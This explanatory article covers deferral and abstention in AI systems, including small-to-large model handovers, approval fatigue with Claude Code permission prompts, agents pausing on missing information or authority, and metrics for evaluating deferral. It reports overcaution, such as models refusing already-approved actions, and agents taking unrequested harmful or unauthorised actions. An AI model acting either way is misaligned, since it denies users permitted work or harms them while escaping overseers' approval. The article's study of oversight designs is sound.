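Signs that an agent will fail may appear only after it has started a task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out when a small model should abandon an answer and pass the task to a larger one. The same reasoning applies to handing a task to a person, though a person would usually cost more.

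Suppose the small model needs T steps, each of which costs k. A handover costs h, a wrong final answer costs L, and the larger model is right with probability q. After t steps, the small model has a probability b of eventually being right. Finishing the task costs (T − t)k + (1 − b)L on average, and handing it over costs h + (1 − q)L. The handover is cheaper when

b < q − h/L + (T − t)k/L.

In Shaikh's simulation, L is 1, q is 0.9, h is 0.15, k is 0.002 and T is 40. With these values, the threshold falls from 83% after the first step to 75% at the end, because less work remains.

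This rule compares handing over now with never handing over. But the small model can also continue and decide later with more evidence. The simulated small model would succeed on 60% of tasks, so the simple rule handed over most tasks at the first step. The best policy kept its threshold at 8% or below until the last step. It got 96.0% of answers right at a lower cost than the simple rule, which got 93.4% right.

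Shaikh also tried a simpler version, with a constant threshold, on 257 programming tasks. The small model alone solved 62.3% of them and the larger one 80.9%. When the small model stopped partway through 37% of the tasks and handed them to the larger one, the two together solved 74.7% of all the tasks and produced slightly less text than the small model would have alone. Letting the small model finish its answer before deciding whether to hand over gave about the same accuracy, but the two models produced 41% more text than the small model alone. These totals count text from both models equally, although text from the larger model costs more. The test used only one pair of models and one run.

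Early in a task, the estimate of success was hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.51), and its AUROC reached 0.76 only at the end. Confident mistakes also remain a problem. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and handovers fell from 47% to 37% of tasks, even though just as many tasks needed them.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

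Many agents also ask for permission before taking particular actions. Claude Code originally asked before every command and file change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced the text of one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

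An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers had caught six of the 116 that it let through, so adding their judgment to the check would have raised the share of blocked commands to only 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it work for longer, so an independent repeat of the study would be valuable. The testers were working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers would be with their own files. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

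Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constantly asking for approval, but points out that 11% of dangerous actions would still go ahead.

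Many users had already reduced the number of prompts themselves. In Anthropic's earlier data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. This approach works for mistakes that users notice and can reverse. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in a separate sample of agents were irreversible, so asking before each of those would require few prompts.

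### Pausing when something specific is missing

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that tests and product statistics reward agents for finishing tasks even when they lack the information or permission to do so safely. They propose "informed abstention", in which the agent pauses before an action because a specific requirement is missing, and says which one. They describe three kinds of gap:

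- In a specification gap, a necessary detail is missing. A manager asks the agent to give Sarah a bonus, but the company employs two Sarahs.
- In a verification gap, the agent can't confirm the state of things, such as whether a server has restarted.
- In an authority gap, nobody has clearly approved a binding or high-impact action, such as a $5,000 payment.

When a requirement for an action isn't met, the agent should ask for the missing detail, run one limited check, or describe the exact action and request approval. The tool and the organisation's policy set these requirements, so the agent should pause even if the model is confident. This matters most for authority, because an agent might know exactly how to delete an old database when nobody has approved the deletion.

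Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models in 144 simulated situations involving staff records and computer servers. The agent should have paused in 120 of them, and the user had already approved the action in the other 24. The table gives results for four models. The first figure in each cell is how often the agent paused when it should have, and the second is how often it went ahead when it should have.

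| Model | Told to be quick | Told to be careful | Careful, with an external check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Claude Opus 4.6 carried out only 29% of approved actions even when told to be quick, so newer models can ask too much as well as too little. GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 approved actions when told to be careful. The external check, which inspected each action before it took effect, improved both figures for all four models.

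However, the check may not account for all of the improvement. Unlike the merely careful agents, the agents with the check were also told not to ask again once the user had confirmed. That instruction alone might explain much of the recovery in approved actions. There were only 24 such situations, so each one changes the second figure by about four percentage points.

The main argument against pausing is that it interrupts work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who has to approve every step can't start a long task and walk away. Pausing also causes delays when one person supervises several agents, because requests queue up for that person's review.

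Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a user spends ten seconds on each prompt and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If the agent asks about everything, the user catches one dangerous action about every 7,400 prompts, or 20 hours. Now suppose the agent asks only about the 1% of actions where a specific requirement is missing, and these actions include half of the dangerous ones. If the user catches 17% of those, as the testers did early in a session, each catch takes about 120 prompts, or 20 minutes.

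The user now catches 8.5% of all dangerous actions, down from 13.6%. To get back to 13.6%, they would have to catch 27% of the dangerous actions they see. They might manage this with so few prompts, especially if they can see exactly what is missing in each case. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they look more closely when the question is less routine. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so this isn't direct evidence that they would catch more dangerous actions.

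## How deferral designs are evaluated

Researchers usually evaluate a system that can abstain by drawing a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. It takes a set of test cases with known answers:

1. Sort the cases from the most to the least confident.
2. Calculate the system's error rate on the first case alone, then on the first two, the first three and so on, up to the whole set.
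3. Plot each error rate against the share of cases kept.

The right-hand end of the curve shows the error rate when the system acts on everything. If confidence is a good guide to accuracy, the curve falls towards the left. A bank can read off the selective risk at whatever coverage its staffing allows.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) reduces the curve to one number, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it as the average of the error rates from step 2. Small differences in procedure can change the result. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) splits its data in five ways and adjusts the confidence scores separately for each split. It warns that merging the five sets of predictions into one curve can give an appreciably different area from averaging the five separate areas.

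### Confident mistakes

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident mistakes. A mistake on the most confident case makes the error rate 100% at the first point of the curve and 50% at the second, and raises it at every later point. Among 1,000 cases, that mistake adds about 11 times as much to the area as one in the middle of the ranking.

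AURC can therefore favour a system that is less accurate and worse at ranking its correct answers above its errors. Suppose two systems each rank ten cases. System A is wrong on its 1st and 10th, and system B on its 4th, 5th and 6th.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 2 | 3 |
| AUROC for detecting mistakes (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.26 |
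| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.18 |

System B makes more mistakes and is worse at ranking them, but it has the better AURC.

The last row shows the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose. They divide the number of mistakes the system keeps by the number of all cases, including those it hands over. This "generalised risk" is the chance that an incoming case ends as a silent failure, meaning a mistake that the system does not pass on. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage, so it is the rate of silent failures averaged over all thresholds. The most confident mistake counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. For a large test set and a system with accuracy a,

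AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The first term shrinks as the confidence signal gets better at ranking mistakes, and the second depends only on accuracy. Improving either always lowers the total.

The choice of measure affects which methods look best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On one dataset of small photographs, a method scored better on AURC than its rival despite lower accuracy and a poorer ranking of its predictions, largely because a few of the rival's 446 mistakes were very confident. The images behind those few mistakes were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may penalise a system for labelling errors in the data.

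*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that AUGRC always ranks two confidence signals for the same model in the same order as AUROC, because the model's accuracy is the same for both. The signal with the better area under the whole curve can also do worse at a particular threshold. In one of the paper's tests it did 8 percentage points worse at the chosen threshold, although the data were not enough to establish which signal was better. A bank that already knows how many payments its analysts can review should compare signals at the corresponding coverage.

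### Mistakes of unequal cost

Both areas usually count every mistake equally. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each of 15,000 questions for language models its own penalty for a wrong answer. To set the penalties, language models compared questions four at a time and picked those where a failure would have the most and the least serious consequences. People judged a selection of the questions as a check. A right answer earns 1 point, as does refusing a question that has no proper answer, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2 points.

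Ranking the models by overall score gives a different order from ranking them by accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5. But it refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and its overall score was slightly lower (0.730 compared with 0.735, on a scale from 0 to 1). Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest overall score, 0.823, although it answered only 62% of the answerable questions correctly.

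This ranking depends on the mix of questions. Half of the benchmark's questions call for a refusal, probably a far larger share than in ordinary use, so the score rewards caution more than many users would. The penalties also come from language models' relative judgments, not from measurements of harm. A bank or hospital can set better penalties because it can estimate the harm its own mistakes cause.

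### High accuracy on the easy cases

Accuracy on the cases a system keeps can rise a lot without anyone being better off. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to distinguish normal from abnormal images of the digestive tract. They tested the networks as a group on 5,909 images whose resolution differed from that of the training images. The group classified 68.3% of all the images correctly, and 85.2% of the quarter (1,477 images) it was most confident about. Reaching the higher accuracy meant leaving the other 4,432 images to people.

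These figures imply that the networks were wrong on about 1,870 images. They kept 220 of these and deferred the other 1,650, but nobody reviewed the deferred images. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the deferred mistakes people would have corrected, or how many new ones they would have made. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues say that the two accuracy figures are not directly comparable, and they propose studying how endoscopists handle the deferred cases.

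Even on the images it kept, the system missed 39% of the abnormal ones, though it was right on 98.5% of the normal ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show this serious weakness. A clinic that let the system decide these cases alone would confidently tell some patients with abnormal images that their images were normal.

The result also depended heavily on the test images. When the training and test images came from the same mix, accuracy was 96.6% overall and 100% on the most confident quarter. As Hendrickx and colleagues note, test data should represent the conditions in which the system will work, including the kinds of cases it is supposed to hand over. (The difference in resolution may not explain the whole drop, because the harder test also left only 837 images for training.)

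### A thousand cases

Suppose a system makes 100 errors when it acts on all of 1,000 cases. If it defers the 200 hardest to people, it makes 40 errors on the 800 it keeps, an accuracy of 95%. It would have made the other 60 errors on the 200 deferred cases, an error rate of 30%. The table shows four possible outcomes for those 200 cases. The last column uses the earlier prices of 100 for an error and 5 for a review.

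| The 200 hardest cases | Errors on the 800 | Errors on the 200 | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decides them | 40 | 60 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Reviewers decide them in time and err on 20% | 40 | 40 | 80 | 9,000 |
| Half the reviews come too late, so the machine's answer stands | 40 | 50 | 90 | 10,000 |
| Reviewers copy the machine | 40 | 60 | 100 | 11,000 |

Accuracy on the 800 cases is 95% in every row. The risk-coverage curve, AURC and AUGRC are also the same in every row, because none of them includes what reviewers do. But deferral lowers the total cost only in the second row. When half the reviews come too late, the bank prevents ten errors, but the 200 reviews cost as much as those errors would have. If waiting itself causes harm, the last two rows are even worse.

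Hendrickx and colleagues list three ways to measure a system at a fixed rate of deferral, none of which measures how well people decide the deferred cases. Prediction quality is the system's accuracy on the cases it keeps. If it keeps 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 760 right, its prediction quality is 95%. Rejection quality compares the machine's error rate on the deferred cases (60 of 200, or 30%) with its error rate on all cases (10%). Combined quality is the share of all cases that the system either kept and got right or deferred and would have got wrong, which is 760 + 60 out of 1,000, or 82%.

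On the combined measure, a system that deferred nothing would even score higher, at 90%, though it is the worse design. This is because the measure counts the 140 deferred cases on which the machine was right as failures. With competent reviewers, deferring those cases takes some time but introduces few errors.

### Machine alone, people alone and random deferral

Whether 80 errors is a good result depends on the alternatives. Suppose the reviewers, who err on 20% of the hard cases, err on only 5% of the easy ones.

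| Design | Total errors | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 100 | 0 |
| People alone | 80 | 1,000 |
| Deferral of 200 cases chosen at random | 96 | 200 |
| Deferral of the 200 hardest cases | 80 | 200 |

Deferral leads to a fifth fewer errors than the machine alone and no fewer than people alone, though it saves people 800 reviews. A vendor could truthfully advertise the comparison with the machine to a hospital where doctors now decide every case, but the hospital would need the comparison with people to judge what it could gain.

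Comparing a deferral rule with random deferral separates the value of the reviewers from the value of the rule. These reviewers are slightly more accurate than the machine on average, so giving them 200 random cases prevents about four errors. The other 16 prevented errors come from the rule's choice of cases. If a rule does no better than random deferral, its confidence signal does not help choose cases, even if total errors fall. Doku got this result with a model that predicted film ratings for a later period, using the count of past ratings as the confidence signal. As the model abstained on more predictions, quality dropped as many times as it did with random abstention.

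*Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compares a deferral rule with random deferral, using intensive care records. The model predicted which of 1,000 patients would stay for more than three days, and it was wrong about 222. The rule deferred 235 predictions, including 81 of the wrong ones. Assuming that reviewers correct 80% of the errors they receive, the rule prevents about 65 errors and leaves about 157. Deferring 235 predictions at random would prevent about 42 and leave about 180, so the rule's choice of which predictions to defer accounts for about 23 of the 65 errors prevented.

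The study's deferral rule combined the model's confidence with scores for the quality of its explanation and its agreement with medical guidelines. The study also tested a simpler rule that used only confidence. Deferring the 235 least confident predictions left 156 errors, so the extra scores did not improve the result.

Nobody reviewed the deferred predictions, so the 80% is an assumption. Yu and colleagues varied it from 50% to 100%, and their rule always did better than random deferral. But the calculation also assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. The model was right on 154 of the deferred predictions. If reviewers changed a tenth of these to wrong answers, they would add about 15 errors. If they changed 42%, deferral would not reduce the total number of errors.

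### What a full evaluation measures

An evaluation of the whole design has to follow every case to its final decision, whoever makes it.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Total harm | The cost of errors on all cases, plus the costs of reviews and delay |
| Time to decision | The whole spread of times from a case's arrival, including the slowest |
| Missed deadlines | How often the fallback decided, and how often it was wrong |
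| Reviewer accuracy on deferred cases | Reviewers' error rate in normal working conditions, next to the machine's on the same cases |
| Effects by group | Errors and waiting times for each group, since abstention can widen the gaps between groups |
| Behaviour in a surge | All of the above when many cases arrive at once |

The last of these needs a deliberate test, because an ordinary month may not contain a surge. In the earlier example of the lone analyst, 74 of the 120 payments on the day of the surge arrive within an hour. If she reviews payments in order and each review takes exactly six minutes, only about five of those 74 get a decision within 30 minutes. About 15 later payments also miss the deadline because they arrive while she is clearing the backlog, which brings the day's total to about 84 late payments.

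A bank can test how a deferral design handles a surge in cases by replaying old payments at several times their normal speed and having real analysts review them as they arrive. The test should also raise the share of payments that the software flags as doubtful, since a blackout or a change in the data can make many cases difficult at once. The bank should record the analysts' accuracy too, because analysts in a hurry may start to copy the software's answers.

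### The decision nobody sees

Reviewer accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. If analysts are right on 80% of the payments deferred to them, that could be much better or much worse than the software would have done. Normally either the software or an analyst decides a case, and nobody sees what the other would have decided.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two situations. In the easier one, the organisation records the machine's answer on every deferred case without using it. Once the right answers are known, the effect of deferral is the reviewers' accuracy on those cases minus the machine's. In the 1,000-case example, that is 80% − 70%, or 10 percentage points.

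Accuracy over all 1,000 cases rises by only 2 points, from 90% to 92%, because deferral changes who decides only a fifth of them. On those 200 cases, accuracy rises by 10 points. A hospital that saw only the overall gain might conclude that its reviewers hardly matter.

Palomba and colleagues applied this method to seven deferral systems and five datasets, one of them artificial. Deferral clearly helped on four of the datasets when the best system for each was used. The exception was classifying galaxies, which the machine generally did better than people. Deferring 10% or 20% of the galaxies seemed to help a little, but the gains could have been due to chance.

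On chest X-rays, deferring a fifth of the cases improved accuracy on those cases by 21 points. The gain was 26 points for male patients, but smaller and not statistically significant for female patients. This evidence is too weak to support Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferral benefits men but not women, because the true gain for women may not be zero and they do not report a test of the difference between the two groups. A hospital that saw this pattern would still have good reason to collect more data on women.

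Recording the machine's answers does not help evaluate the cases it decides itself, because there are no human decisions to compare them with. Evaluators can therefore use the log to check whether the system defers too many cases, but not whether it defers too few.

### Comparing cases near the threshold

Evaluation is harder when each case has an answer from only one decider. For example, a vendor may refuse to give an outside auditor the machine's answers on deferred cases. A hospital that introduces software for part of its caseload lacks the doctors' answers instead, because they no longer read the cases that the software decides.

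Palomba and colleagues suggest evaluating deferral with regression discontinuity. Suppose a bank defers a payment to an analyst when the software's estimated chance of error is at least 15%. Payments at 14.9% and 15.1% are almost alike, but the software decides the first and an analyst decides the second. The evaluator plots accuracy against the estimated chance of error, fits a line on each side of the threshold, and measures the jump between the two lines. If the software is right 85% of the time just below the threshold and analysts are right 91% of the time just above it, deferral raises accuracy by 6 percentage points at the threshold.

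The jump also shows which way to move the threshold. If only errors matter, the best threshold is where the jump is zero. If each review costs 5 and each error costs 100, the best threshold is where analysts are 5 percentage points more accurate than the software. The bank should defer more payments if the jump is larger than this, and fewer if it is smaller.

On their artificial dataset, Palomba and colleagues found that the system was most accurate when it kept between 40% and 50% of cases and deferred the rest to people. In that range, the difference in accuracy between people and the machine at the threshold was too small to distinguish from zero. When the system kept only 20% of cases, people were 36 points less accurate than the machine at the threshold, and when it kept 60%, they were 48 points more accurate.

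The method measures the effect only at the threshold, so it doesn't measure the effect for payments with a 40% chance of error. It also needs many cases close to the threshold. With 100 payments on each side, the 6-point gain has a margin of error of about 9 points, and reducing that to 3 points takes 900 payments on each side. On the real datasets, most of the jumps that Palomba and colleagues measured were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

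The third weakness is the assumption that accuracy would not jump at the threshold if the decider stayed the same. If the bank also texts customers to confirm any payment above 15%, for instance, the jump includes the effect of the text message. Evaluators can sometimes disprove this assumption but can never prove it.

Random assignment avoids this assumption. The bank could randomly assign every payment with an estimated chance of error between 10% and 20% to either the system or a person, then compare the results. The comparison covers the whole band, and the experiment does little harm because the two options are about equally good there. Palomba and colleagues consider random assignment generally impractical for deferral systems. Limiting it to a narrow band answers much of that objection, since clear-cut payments are not assigned at random.

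Neither method works if the bank never learns the right answer, as often happens with blocked payments. It would have to investigate a sample of them, for instance by contacting the customers.

### Checking the cases the system keeps

An organisation can estimate how often the system is wrong on the cases it keeps by auditing a random sample of them. In the 1,000-case example, the system gets 5% of these cases wrong. Auditing 100 of them would reveal about five errors, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Auditing 400 would halve that margin.

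The auditors' mistakes can distort the result. Suppose they check 400 cases, of which the machine got 20 wrong, and they err on 5% of cases. They would object to 19 of the 20 wrong answers but also to 19 of the 380 right ones. The machine's apparent error rate would be 9.5%, almost twice the true rate of 5%. A second person should therefore settle each disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from the machine. The auditors shouldn't see the machine's answer, or they may just agree with it.

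A random sample contains few members of small groups. If a group makes up 2% of cases, a random audit of 400 cases will include about eight from that group, which is too few to estimate its error rate. The organisation can sample small groups more heavily and correct for this when it calculates the overall error rate.

### Trials of whole workflows

All these methods compare individual cases and assume that the choice of decider for one case doesn't affect the others. Palomba and colleagues state this assumption. A review queue violates it, because each extra payment makes other payments wait. If the bank randomly assigned individual payments, the comparison would show that analysts are more accurate, but it would miss most of the delay from the extra reviews, because they slow payments in both groups.

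A trial can randomly assign whole days, teams or hospitals to work with or without deferral. Because it counts final outcomes, it also captures changes in how people behave once they know that the software has found a case difficult. The MASAI trial in breast screening compared two complete ways of working in this way, but it assigned individual women.

Such a trial needs about 3,200 cases in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8%. It needs more if it assigns cases to groups by whole day or team, because cases from the same day or team tend to resemble each other. A bank with 10,000 payments a day could finish quickly, but a clinic might take years, and its software might change in the meantime.

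A trial also measures only the combined effect of the design's parts. If deferral doesn't help, the cause could be a poor confidence signal, inaccurate reviewers or late answers, and each has a different remedy. The organisation can identify the cause by recording the machine's answer, the reviewer's answer and the time of each during the trial.
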